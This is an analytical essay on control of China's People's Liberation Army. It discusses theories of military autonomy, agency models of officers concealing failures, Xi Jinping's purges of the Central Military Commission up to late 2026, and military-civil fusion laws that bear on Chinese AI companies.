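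If that is right, a PLA officer's freedom might show that indoctrination has worked. But the argument uses Huntington's terms too loosely. His professional officer serves any legitimate government, not just a party whose beliefs he shares. If the party trusts an officer because he shares its beliefs, Huntington could fairly have called that the most successful form of subjective control.

Most of this literature examines how free the army is as an organisation. *Analysing Chinese Civil–Military Relations* (2018) instead examines how free individual officers are in their own work, using interviews with serving personnel and a study of two of China's top military academies. It found that both professional freedom and direct political control varied with an officer's level in the hierarchy and with the subject. A hypothetical lecturer might be free to decide how to teach tactics but not how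 to teach party history. If autonomy varies in this way, there is no single answer to how autonomous the PLA is. An academy probably allows more latitude than a missile brigade does, so the study is better evidence that autonomy varies than of how much autonomy officers have across the force.

### Obedience as a bargain

The idea that Chinese officers are becoming professionals in something like Huntington's sense goes back to Ellis Joffe, Harlan Jencks and Paul Godwin. According to Bickford's *A Retrospective on the Study of Chinese Civil-Military Relations Since 1979*, Jencks adapted Huntington to a party army by arguing that a Chinese officer can't be neutral between parties but can be politically "quiescent", accepting party rule and otherwise concentrating on military work. Jencks thought that modern weapons would produce such officers under any political system. He relied partly on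 Roman Kolkowicz's research on the Soviet army, whose officers had come to see commissars as a threat to their professional ethos.

Joffe later introduced the phrase "conditional compliance", and James Mulvenon built it into a full model, which Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010) review in *Civil-Military Relations in China: Assessing the PLA's Role in Elite Politics*. The model describes an unspoken bargain in which civilian leaders get the army's loyalty, especially if someone challenges party rule, and officers expect to run purely military affairs, receive enough money for modernisation, and have a say in the foreign policy that affects them most, such as policy on Taiwan. Shambaugh describes a similar understanding with Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989 to 2002. The generals would defer to Jiang as long as he supported their budgets and professional goals. Mulvenon argued that the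 army ought to have more bargaining power than the new civilian leaders, because they lacked military standing and would need the army in a crisis.

The best test of this came in 1998, when Jiang ordered the army out of most commercial activity. Deng Xiaoping had let the army go into business during the 1980s to make up for small budgets, and it came to own hotels, nightclubs and pharmaceutical companies. Corruption followed. Most specialists had expected the civilian leaders to curb only the worst excesses, and after the order many analysts inferred that Jiang must have bought the generals' consent with generous compensation.

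Kiselycznyk and Saunders looked for evidence that the army was compensated for giving up its businesses and did not find it. The defence budget rose by 12.7 percent in 1999, hardly more than the 12 percent of the year before, and the army seems to have complained. Mulvenon suggested that there may have been hidden additions to the budget. But Kiselycznyk and Saunders think the episode suggests that the army had less bargaining power than most analysts believed. They also note that officers disagreed about whether the businesses were worth keeping, which would have made the order easier to enforce.

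A more general weakness of conditional compliance is that its defenders can explain any act of obedience by saying that the party must have met the army's conditions. Unless they state those conditions beforehand, no act of obedience can count against the model. The record of forecasts is also poor. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that most models predicted a large military role in the succession from Deng to Jiang, which did not happen. Michael Swaine, one of the most careful analysts of the period, described four possible outcomes, and the one he ranked least likely was closest to what happened.

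According to Saunders and Wuthnow (2019), in *Large and In Charge*, the 1998 order succeeded only in part, because close relatives of senior officers took over many of the businesses. Individual officers had found a way around the order without the army as a body refusing it, and a theory of bargaining between two institutions does little to explain that.

### What officers can hide

Agency theory is better suited to it. The theory covers any case in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Feaver used it to explain shirking by American officers. Saunders and Wuthnow apply it to China, with the party as principal and the PLA as agent.

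In the basic calculation, an officer weighs what he would gain by evading an order, *g*, against the chance of being caught, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *F*. He complies when *pF* is greater than *g*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a colonel would gain 10 units by falsely reporting that a new guidance system works, and that the penalty for being caught is 50. He lies if the chance of being caught is below 20 percent, because the expected penalty is then smaller than the gain. At 10 percent the expected penalty is 5, so he lies, while at 30 percent it is 15, so he tells the truth.

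The chance of being caught depends on whether anyone inspects the project and whether the inspector understands what he sees. An inspector who visits half of all projects and recognises six false reports in ten will catch 30 percent of the liars. If he doesn't understand the technology and recognises only one false report in ten, he will catch 5 percent. Even if he then visited every project, he would catch only 10 percent, and the colonel would still gain by lying. If he continued to visit only half, the party would have to raise the penalty from 50 to more than 200 to deter the colonel.

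Harsher penalties would also fall on some honest officers, because new technology often fails through nobody's fault and an inspector can't always tell an honest failure from a lie. Suppose the inspector punishes 5 percent of liars and 4 percent of honest officers. Lying then adds only one percentage point to the colonel's risk, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter him. Long before penalties reached that level, sensible officers would stop volunteering for difficult projects.

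The party could instead try to reduce what officers gain from evasion. Political education can be understood this way, since an officer who shares the party's aims has less to gain by deceiving it. But the commissars who are supposed to instil those aims are officers too, and Saunders and Wuthnow note that some monitors were complicit in the corruption.

Before Xi's reforms, the two authors write, the party had limited insight into the army's finances, its research and development, and perhaps some of its operations. The army was often reluctant to share intelligence or details of its capabilities with top leaders or with the foreign ministry, which ranked below it. Only the chairman of the CMC connected the civilian leadership to the army. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study by the German research institute SWP, describes the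 PLA's structures and decision-making as still opaque after the reforms.

Open defiance, such as when some units refused orders in 1989, is rare and hard to miss. The agency model concerns less visible behaviour, which makes it both plausible for China and hard to test there. Three episodes often come up in arguments about the PLA's autonomy.

### The arrests of October 1976

Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of four leading radicals, including Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, whom the party called the "Gang of Four". Ye Jianying, the defence minister and a marshal, helped plan the operation, and the unit that guarded the party's leaders carried it out. The four never returned to power.

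In 1976 the generals had their own reasons to want the radicals gone, since the radicals had built up an armed urban militia that could have become a rival to the army. These motives do not establish that the army chose China's next government. Shambaugh includes 1976 among the years when the military sought a role in high party affairs, but he thinks it plausible that politicians pulled the army in at a time of unrest and party weakness. He also says the army did not balk at arresting the Gang of Four because it saw such tasks as a normal part of its work.

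Perlmutter and LeoGrande go further and treat the arrests as a fight inside the party, in which one faction used its officers against another and nobody questioned the party's supremacy. They name Deng Xiaoping as Hua's partner, which can't be right as stated, because Deng had lost his posts that April and did not get them back until 1977. Ye is a better example for their argument because he was both a marshal and a vice-chairman of the party, the kind of dual figure they had in mind.

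Their explanation seems stronger. After the arrests, Hua, a civilian politician, became chairman of both the party and the CMC, and the generals did not take power themselves. The episode shows that a faction with generals on its side can settle a succession, but it is weak evidence that the army was pursuing its own professional interests. It also comes from a period when the two elites had not yet separated, so it is a poor guide to how a more specialised officer corps would behave.

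### The satellite and the stealth fighter

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and scattered debris through a busy band of orbits. The foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm it. On 11 January 2011 the J-20 stealth fighter made a test flight while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to see Hu Jintao, then China's leader. Gates asked Hu about the flight and told reporters afterwards that the civilian leadership had seemed surprised.

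Some observers wondered whether the army was making its own foreign policy. Saunders and Wuthnow consider several explanations possible but find it most convincing that nobody had kept Hu and his advisers informed of the operational details and timing. They do not think the army had gone rogue, but they agree with Andrew Scobell, another specialist on the PLA, that it could act "roguishly", in ways that embarrassed the party's leaders.

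An anti-satellite weapon takes years and a good deal of money to develop, and Hu had chaired the CMC since 2004, so he very probably knew that the army was developing one. But he may not have known the day of the test, and perhaps he had nobody from the foreign ministry to explain how the test would harm China abroad.

The agency model fits these facts only loosely. An officer who fails to mention a date risks little, because no one can easily prove that the omission was deliberate. But the model also requires a gain from evasion, and nobody has shown what the officers gained by not telling Hu. Bad coordination would produce the same result without any conflict of interest. Hu may also have known and found it useful to appear surprised, but that seems less likely for the J-20, since looking uninformed about his own air force in front of a foreign defence secretary had no obvious benefit for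 him.

The public evidence can't settle which of these is true. Before the J-20 flew, Kiselycznyk and Saunders complained that a lack of reliable information forces analysts of the PLA to rely on indirect evidence and dubious sources. The two tests do support the narrower claim that a chairman with full legal command of the army could apparently be surprised by it, even though no officer had disobeyed him, because nobody had asked him to decide the matter.

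### A technology that generals understand better than the party

If the generals came to understand a new military technology much better than the party's leaders did, Perlmutter and LeoGrande would expect the leaders to leave more of the decisions about it to the army. The agency model also predicts that officers would conceal more, such as failed trials, the real limits of a system, or the date of a test. Conditional compliance predicts that they would also ask for more in return for their loyalty, probably starting with money. None of these theories predicts a coup. The officers would still outwardly obey, so an outsider might see no change.

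Evidence that the party's leaders had cancelled a technical programme the generals wanted, gave them nothing in return for their consent, and met no quiet evasion afterwards would seriously weaken this view. In a similar case, the 1998 order met the first two conditions but not the third. Evidence that the leaders regularly learned of dates and failures as early as the generals did would also count against the view, although only someone with access to the CMC's papers could establish that.

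Fear of punishment might also outweigh the advantage that officers gain from their expertise. Stalin's officers knew far more about modern war than he did, but he purged them anyway. Xi's purges of senior officers since 2023 suggest that he too will impose very heavy penalties, though they also suggest that earlier monitoring had failed.

The most doubtful assumption is that the generals are the ones who understand the technology. If civilian scientists understand it equally well, the party can ask them to check the army's claims. In the invented example, an adviser who recognises six false reports in ten restores the 30 percent chance of being caught, and the colonel tells the truth again. The argument for military autonomy is therefore strongest for weapons the army develops in secret, and weakest for technology that civilians invent and the army buys. If private companies build China's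 most capable AI systems, their engineers may know more than either the generals or the party's leaders, and both would need a way to check what the engineers told them.

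## The case that control has passed from the party to Xi Jinping

Some scholars think the PLA's orders now come from Xi Jinping personally, rather than from the party as an institution, and that the party's other bodies confirm what he has already decided. Most accounts treat the party as the institution that gives the orders, whether they see the PLA as a loyal instrument or as a profession that bargains.

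### Less delegation without more oversight

Jaehwan Lim's *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?* makes this argument in the most detail. Lim, a scholar at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan (not the Singaporean major who wrote about commissars), separates two choices any ruler faces: how much power to give the army and how closely to watch how it uses that power.

By 2012, in his view, the party had given the army too much authority and too little oversight. The general staff drafted China's military strategy, and a meeting of senior officers adopted it. No civilian party office had the expertise to offer a rival plan. Officers controlled promotions, and the army investigated its own corruption in secret. The CMC's chairman, its only civilian, usually knew little about military affairs, so he relied on a few senior generals who in practice ran the army.

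Xi dealt with the excessive delegation. Soon after taking power he told senior officers that the army was "first and foremost a fighting force", and he ranked preparation for war above the peacetime jobs it had taken on under Hu Jintao. Many officers welcomed this because they saw those jobs as a distraction. Xi then broke up the four general departments.

Xi did much less about oversight, and some of his changes reduced it. Before the 2016 reforms, the party secretary of a region often served as "first commissar" of its reserve units, which gave a local civilian some say over them. The reforms ended this practice. Until 2015 Xi took civilian Politburo members on visits to the troops, but since then only officers have accompanied him. Lim adds that no other civilian in the Politburo may handle military affairs, and that no party body outside the army may interfere in its appointments or discipline.

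Meanwhile power inside the CMC moved towards the chairman. Under Hu the commission had 11 members, including the heads of the services, and was turning into an ordinary party committee whose members divided the work among themselves. In 2017 Xi cut it to seven members, leaving out the service chiefs. The next year he made Zhong Shaojun, a civilian aide who had followed him to Beijing, director of the CMC's General Office, which manages the flow of information through the commission.

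Lim concludes that Xi has made control of the army personal and that this weakens the party's control. But if the army mostly ran itself before 2012, as Lim's own evidence suggests, the Politburo had little control to lose, and Xi took his new power mainly from the generals. The party instead lost the chance to build the civilian oversight it had always lacked.

The chapter *Subjective Conditional Control* (2023), whose subtitle refers to the return of the strongman, makes a related argument. It argues that Xi has used the army as a power base at home and an instrument of foreign policy, and that he could not have become so dominant without first controlling it. The army's standing rose with his, even while he destabilised it with purges. The title seems to combine Huntington's subjective control with the "conditional compliance" that Joffe and Mulvenon described, in which the army obeys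 because it gets something back. Lim's account partly fits this idea, since he thinks Xi took care not to threaten the army's corporate interests. But the purges since 2023 make it hard to say what conditions the generals could still enforce.

### From seven members to two

The party congress of October 2022 was followed by a new CMC of seven men. By November 2026 five of them had gone.

| Member in 2022 | Role | Position in November 2026 |
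|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, and defence minister in 2023 | The party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Director of the Political Work Department | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
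| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman and Politburo member |

The purge began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister later that year. He Weidong, the officer most involved in exercises around Taiwan, last appeared in public in March 2025. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party and the military had expelled him, Miao Hua and seven others. Days later the Central Committee made Zhang Shengmin a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

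On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the most senior general in the army, and Liu Zhenli. Zhang had close family ties to Xi, and he and Liu were among the very few serving Chinese officers who had fought in a war. In an editorial, PLA Daily accused the two men of fuelling political and corruption problems that threatened the party's absolute leadership. It also claimed that they had "seriously trampled on and undermined" the chairman's authority (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*).

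The charge concerns the chairman responsibility system, the rule that gives Xi the final decision on every major military question. Lim, who wrote before the two generals fell, called its revival largely rhetorical. He argued that leaders talk about the rule when they sense a challenge to their authority, and that repeating it doesn't change any institution. The rule is more than rhetoric, because it can help to end the career of the army's top general, but Lim may still be right that it adds nothing to the party's oversight.

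Nobody has published what Zhang did to violate the chairman responsibility system. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* draws on two later PLA Daily articles to argue that he had disagreed with Xi about how to develop the army. Joint training under him had fallen behind the goals Xi set for 2027, the army's centenary, and the foundation thinks this amounted politically to defying Xi's orders. If so, an officer can violate the system by making slow progress as well as by openly refusing orders.

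The formal steps took nine months. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state version of the CMC. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) adds that two other former senior officers lost their seats in the legislature that day, including Xi's former aide Zhong Shaojun.

On 21 September the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the findings against them: they formed self-serving cliques, were disloyal and dishonest to the party, and took huge bribes for promotions. It does not include the phrase about trampling on the chairman's authority. The Politburo acted on reports from the CMC, which by then consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general who oversaw the investigations.

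The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members attended, compared with the 205 elected at the 2022 congress. The members also gave Zhang Shengmin, a CMC vice-chairman, the Politburo seat that vice-chairmen have normally held since Mao's time.

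Press reports of the plenum can exaggerate its military side. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) mentions 33 party expulsions alongside the CMC's empty seats, but only 16 of those cases came from the CMC. The full Chinese text, on a Central Military Commission news site, names all 33 people whose expulsion the plenum confirmed. The 16 CMC cases included Zhang, Liu, the former army commander Li Qiaoming and Zhong Shaojun. The other 17 came from the party's civilian discipline commission and included Ma Xingrui, who had joined the Politburo in 2022. (Another civilian, Li Yunze, lost his party posts but kept his membership.)

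The communiqué announces no new members of the CMC, although the Central Committee has the power to choose them and Xi had gone nine months without a chief of the Joint Staff. In early November, Mann still counted two of the seven seats as filled. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright 2026) relays the latest report, from the *New York Times* of 13 November, which concerns Zhang Shengmin's leading part in the purges and mentions no appointments.

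Xi may prefer a two-member CMC, or he may have run short of candidates. In February, Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias could find only three officers of the right grade untouched by the purges, none of them even an alternate member of the Central Committee (CSIS, *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*). Xi could also be redesigning the CMC, since the party's constitution does not fix which posts it must include. The reason may not be clear until the next party congress, in the second half of 2027.

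### How many officers have gone

In the most careful public count, Lin and colleagues at CSIS found 36 generals and lieutenant generals who had been officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. The total of 101 runs to 20 February 2026, so it excludes what the legislature and the plenum did later that year. It also excludes officers below lieutenant general, because too little is public about them.

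Nearly two-thirds of the 101 cases are inferred. The researchers counted an officer as possibly purged if he missed meetings he should have attended. This is sensible because China often announces dismissals a year late, but it can mislead. Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theatre, disappeared from view, reappeared, and only then lost his post. The plenum's list, however, confirmed that several officers who had disappeared from view had been purged.

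Taylor Fravel, in the CSIS collection, compared the same cases with the number of leadership posts in the PLA. There are about 176: six on the CMC, 25 at the grade of theatre commander and 145 at the grade below. Counting each post once, even if it lost more than one holder, he found that the purge had affected about 52 percent of them. It had affected every post at theatre-commander grade, but only about 38 percent of those one grade down.

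The figures are more extreme for full generals. Lin and colleagues count 47 officers who held that rank in 2022 or reached it afterwards, and 41 of them have been purged or may have been. Of the 35 officers Xi himself promoted to full general from 2020 onwards, investigators appear to have looked into 32, and 29 of those were purged or probably were. Of the other three, one had died and two had held the rank only since December 2025.

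John Culver makes the best historical comparison, with the three years after the killings in Beijing in June 1989, when rival camps fought for control of the army. By mid-1992 six of the seven regional commanders had gone and the CMC had shrunk from ten members to four. Two half-brothers, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, led much of that purge, until Deng Xiaoping's side removed them as well, just before the party congress of 1992. The CMC has therefore been small before, and the general who now runs the investigations could be removed too, as the Yangs were. But in 1989 the army's leaders were divided over an order to use force, and two camps were visibly competing. Outsiders can't see a second camp this time, and Culver thinks Xi's purge goes further.

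### Rival explanations

No independent court tests the charges, so outsiders are left with what RUSI's *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics* calls a guessing game. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) tried to reduce the guesswork by studying the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged between July 2023 and December 2025.

He found the most support for the official reason, or something close to it: Xi wanted an army ready for war by 2027 and found that corruption had made it unready. In June 2024 Xi gathered senior officers at Yan'an and told inspectors to widen the search. Of the 15 men on the list up to then, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Of the 25 after that, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders. Another three have no clear date. The investigation seems to have started with faulty missiles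 and spread to promotions and training. The inspectors' orders for 2025, to look for exercises that departed from real combat, also fit this pattern.

Thomas Christensen, also writing for CSIS, calls corruption a red herring. He argues that anyone near the top of the PLA has paid, taken or tolerated bribes, so corruption cannot explain why one general fell and another did not. The argument is good, but weaker at the highest rank. If 41 of 47 full generals really have fallen, a fault that nearly all of them shared explains the purge quite well, though not its timing or why Zhang Shengmin survived.

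The CSIS figures also cast doubt on Wuthnow's argument that Xi, unlike Stalin, spared most senior officers because he would need their skill in a war. The Pentagon's list of confirmed and near-certain cases fits the claim that he spared most of them, but the claim fails for full generals if most of CSIS's suspected cases are real.

Rumours mostly attribute the purges to a factional struggle in which a "Fujian clique" around He Weidong and Miao Hua lost to an old guard around Zhang Youxia. Zhang and Tran (2025), in *Political Purification and Strategic Realignment in the PLA*, point out that most of the nine generals purged in October 2025 had links to the old Nanjing Military Region or to its 31st Group Army, where He and Miao had both served. Wuthnow finds a similar pattern in his longer list, where 18 of the 43 had worked with or near He, including seven who had belonged to He's leadership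 team in the Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, between 2019 and 2022.

But only four of the 43, including He and Miao, had served in the 31st Group Army, and most had no career link to either man. The political commissar who served with He in the Eastern Theatre was not purged, and it is hard for a commander to organise a clique without his commissar knowing. Wuthnow also cites Daniel Mattingly's study of 12,000 promotions, which found that ties to a vice-chairman mattered much less under Xi than before. If Zhang's faction did win in October 2025, it kept its advantage for only three months. The September finding about "self-serving cliques" gives the factional explanation some official support, but a leader who distrusts all networks would use the same words.

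That leads to insecurity. Guoguang Wu, whom Wuthnow discusses, thinks Xi follows a "Stalin logic" in which a leader keeps removing people, including his own appointees, because anyone with enough power to be useful could also threaten him. This explains Zhang Youxia's removal better than anything else. Once He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu were the only CMC members with experience of commanding operations, and Zhang was the son of a revolutionary general and had a following of his own. The theory explains the removal of the other officers less well, since none of the 43 had served with Zhang in his old group army and few had any notable tie to him.

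In 1989 senior commanders resisted the use of the army against demonstrators, and Culver thinks Xi wants to be certain that nobody would do so again.

Reports that Zhang leaked nuclear secrets to the United States have circulated since January. Christensen doubts them because a treason charge is a convenient way to silence a popular general's friends. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, also mentions reports that Zhang had failed to restrain relatives and close associates. Neither allegation appears in Xinhua's account of the findings.

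Analysts also disagree about whether the purge shows that Xi is strong. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) describes how the CMC has become an extension of his will. He removed two vice-chairmen and the chief of the Joint Staff, and no unit is known to have resisted. But Wuthnow observes that a leader in full control should not have needed to remove them. At Gutian in 2014, Xi ordered the officer corps to clean itself up, and around the same time he made examples of two former vice-chairmen, but corruption still spread among men he had promoted.

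These judgements are compatible. Xi can dismiss any general he likes, but he has not been able to make the generals behave as he wants when he isn't watching. Zhong Shaojun's fall illustrates both points. Lim had cited Zhong's appointment as evidence of personal control, because it put Xi's own man in charge of the commission's paperwork. Eight years later the party expelled Zhong too. Xi had either lost trust in the man he chose to keep him informed or learned that he had been wrong to trust him.

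Corruption and poor readiness are the best-supported explanations for the removal of most of the officers who fell before 2026. In Zhang Youxia's case, Xi's concern for his own authority probably mattered more. Christensen thinks the two kinds of explanation may not be separate, because Xi could take a failure to meet his goals as a sign of disloyalty. This is to be expected under personal control, because if loyalty means delivering what one man wants, any failure to deliver looks disloyal, whereas a party committee can judge that a general is loyal but not good enough.

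### Advice, information and command

The reduction of the CMC to two men mainly affects the advice Xi hears before deciding, since he could already overrule the other six members. On the old CMC, he could hear the chief of the Joint Staff say that a plan would work and the head of political work object that the officers assigned to it were not up to the job. His one remaining colleague is a career commissar who has specialised in discipline and personnel and has never run operations. Wuthnow concludes that the CMC no longer functions as a source of military advice for Xi, or as a high command that could plan a national campaign.

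Xi can still telephone a theatre commander or summon the acting head of a department. The fifteen bodies under the CMC still exist, and Suyash Desai, another CSIS contributor, found that the number of exercises in the commands facing India stayed about the same through the purges. But the officers in these posts are junior, often new, and know what happened to their predecessors.

Christensen fears that officers will send Xi only good news, especially if Zhang and Liu fell because they doubted that the army could be ready by 2027. Harsher punishment would not help if reporting a failure is more likely to ruin an officer than hiding it. If, to use invented numbers, a frank report carries a 20 percent risk of punishment and a false one 15 percent, an officer has reason to lie. Doubling the penalty doubles the expected punishment for both, so he still does. Xi would have to make bad news safer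 to deliver or lies easier to detect.

Detection has probably become harder. Xi's reforms were supposed to give him separate sources of information in the political department, the military courts and prosecutors, the inspectors and the General Office. Wuthnow notes that the purge has removed leaders from the first two and that there are signs of turmoil in the General Office. He thinks only the inspectors remain untouched, and worries that they will become a vested interest. The purge may have reached the inspectors too, because Lin and colleagues record two purged or possibly purged leaders in the Discipline Inspection Commission. Xi now depends heavily on Zhang Shengmin's commission to tell him which officers are honest, and he has few ways to check the commission's own honesty.

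Vacancies weaken command further down. In February Lin and colleagues examined 52 key posts and found 11 with a confirmed holder, 23 with an acting one and 12 apparently empty; they could not determine the status of the other six. Routine patrols increased in 2025, but large exercises seem to have suffered. In 2024 the army had begun exercises within four days of events in Taiwan that Beijing disliked. In April 2025, with the Eastern Theatre's leaders gone, it took 19 days to begin a drill, which was smaller and poorly organised. Politics might explain the delay, but probably not the drill's poor quality. By August 2026 Xi had put new full generals in some important commands, though CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many others.

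Wuthnow, writing for CSIS, warns against assuming that the damage will last. The replacements will be younger, better educated and more familiar with new technology, and Xi will have vetted them more carefully. They may run a better army by the end of the decade. They will also owe their careers to him and have less standing than Zhang Youxia had, so they will find it harder to advise him against a war.

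### Succession

Xi is now the only civilian on the CMC. Chinese leaders have usually prepared a successor by making him a civilian vice-chairman, and Xi himself got the post in 2010, two years before he became party leader. Brian Hart, another CSIS contributor, expects Xi to keep his position at the 2027 congress, which would leave him in charge until at least 2032. Hart would therefore be surprised if Xi appointed a civilian vice-chairman soon, since everyone would treat that person as the heir.

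If Xi died or became too ill to rule before naming one, the commission would be left with a single general until the Central Committee chose a new chairman. In 1976 Hua Guofeng could rely on Ye Jianying, a marshal whom both the party and the army respected. Zhang Youxia was the closest to such a figure in the present army. Zhang Shengmin has a Politburo seat, but he has spent years investigating his colleagues, and it is unclear how many commanders would follow him. A new chairman would inherit all of Xi's legal powers over the PLA but would have to work out for himself which officers to trust.

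Xi might also leave office in stages. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but stayed on as CMC chairman for two more years, which weakened Hu Jintao from the start. If Xi did the same, the new party leader would not command the party's army until Xi gave up the chairmanship.

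## How far military-civil fusion puts AI firms at the army's service

Xi Jinping can give the PLA any order, but companies, not the PLA, build China's leading AI systems, and most of them make their money from cloud services, apps and chatbots. The party hopes to draw them into defence work through military-civil fusion. American officials have described the policy as a legal duty to hand technology to the army, while several specialists on China's defence industry have described it as a scheme that most companies stayed out of.

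### From the Third Front to a national strategy

Chinese leaders have tried to combine civilian and military industry since 1964, according to *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021). That year, the government began moving heavy industry inland, out of reach of an American or Soviet attack. This "Third Front" eventually took in nearly half of China's defence production, and many of its factories did not survive the Mao era. Under Deng Xiaoping, arms factories made civilian goods, and the PLA opened 101 of its airports and 29 of its ports to civilian use.

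Deng's version of the policy mostly helped the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), and Xi made it a national strategy in March 2015. Xi puts more weight on companies helping the army.

According to Lafferty, Chinese analysts favored fusion because they had concluded that new technology now usually appears first in the civilian economy, and that more than 80 percent of the technology in leading armies' equipment has civilian uses too. They also believed that the Soviet Union had ruined itself by trying to match American military spending, so they wanted each investment to serve both civilian and military needs. The national AI plan of July 2017 called for fusion so that the armed forces could use companies' advances.

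For years nobody was in charge of military-civil fusion. A 2010 guideline on weapons research spread responsibility over at least 20 bodies under the CMC and the State Council. From 2012 a group of officials from 23 departments met every year, but they all held the same rank, so none could overrule another. In January 2017 the party created the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, chaired by Xi. Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee became vice-chairmen, and one of them, Zhang Gaoli, ran its office. The CMC's two vice-chairmen also had seats, which gave the generals a say in industrial policy, but the commission did not put companies under their command.

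### The policy goes quiet

By the end of the 2010s, the publicity around military-civil fusion had become a liability. In 2020 the American government cited the policy when it barred some Chinese students and researchers and restricted investment in companies that supported the PLA. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and the outlines of the five-year plans issued in 2021 and 2026 omit it.

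Martinson calls this a cover-up in QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026). He points out that the party's charter still listed fusion among its seven strategies after the 2022 revision, and that Shandong province's fusion commission was still working in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 five-year plan has almost nothing on fusion, but an appendix promises a separate provincial plan for it, so Martinson infers that there is also an unpublished national plan. A laboratory in Qingdao that works with the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued the same research on undersea warfare.

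This is good evidence that the organisations survived, but weaker evidence that they achieved much, because a provincial office can exist for years without persuading a single AI company to work for the army. Martinson's most detailed examples come from marine research, where the institutes already had navy partners. He is right that a policy can continue after officials stop mentioning it, but their silence also means that outsiders can't judge from official documents how well it works.

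Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, agrees that the authorities censored the term "military-civil fusion" in 2019, and identifies "integrated national strategic system" as its successor. Xi first used the new phrase at a meeting of the fusion commission in 2017. Five official outlets together used it fewer than 20 times a year until 2022. In March 2023 Xi discussed it with military delegates to the legislature, and the outlets used it 127 times in the first nine months of that year.

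National strategic integration is broader than fusion. Xi's priorities for it included technological self-reliance, a stronger defence industry, larger strategic reserves and the PLA's goals for 2027. Cheung counts AI among the emerging technologies it covers. A scholar at the PLA's National Defence University wrote that the fusion commission designs and supervises national strategic integration. Cheung thinks the commission probably shares this work with the Central Science and Technology Commission, the party's new body for science policy.

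Cheung expected officials to publish very little about the new policy, the integrated national strategic system, but Article 4 of the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law now names it (党建网, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). The phrase was not in the draft that NPC Observer posted in April 2026, so it was added before the legislature's standing committee passed the law in August.

### The laws behind the strong reading

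No single Chinese law quite requires companies to share their technology with the PLA, but five laws together go some way towards such a duty. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, made a stronger claim in January 2020, when he said that Chinese companies must "under penalty of law, share technology with the Chinese military". That would make any civilian AI system in China available to the PLA.

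The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the most famous of these laws. Its Article 7 requires that any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", in the rough translation *2017 PRC NationalIntelligenceLaw* (2017). China Justice Observer, a legal website, adds that intelligence departments may require any relevant organisation to help. The law also covers the army's intelligence services. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* explains that Article 3 leaves military intelligence entirely to the CMC. An army intelligence officer could therefore probably demand a chatbot company's user records, and the company would have to keep the demand secret. It would be harder for the officer to use this law to make the company design a drone, because designing weapons is not intelligence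 work.

The National Security Law of 2015 imposes a wider duty, which explicitly covers the army and is not limited to intelligence work. According to China Justice Observer, citizens and organisations must give "necessary support and assistance" to the police, the state security services and "relevant military organs". The word "necessary" weakens the duty, because a company and a general could disagree about what it covers.

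The Data Security Law is narrower. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security services need data to protect national security or investigate a crime (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). The article does not mention the army, which would have to go through those services or rely on another law.

Under Article 7 of the National Defence Law, enterprises "shall support and participate" in national defence (China Justice Observer, *Law of China on National Defense*). This duty is broad, but the article states a principle and sets out no procedure. Article 51 more concretely allows the state to "expropriate or requisition" equipment, premises and other property for mobilisation, and local governments must then pay fair compensation for direct losses (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020). Such property plainly includes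 data centres and probably includes trained models, though the article was not written with models in mind.

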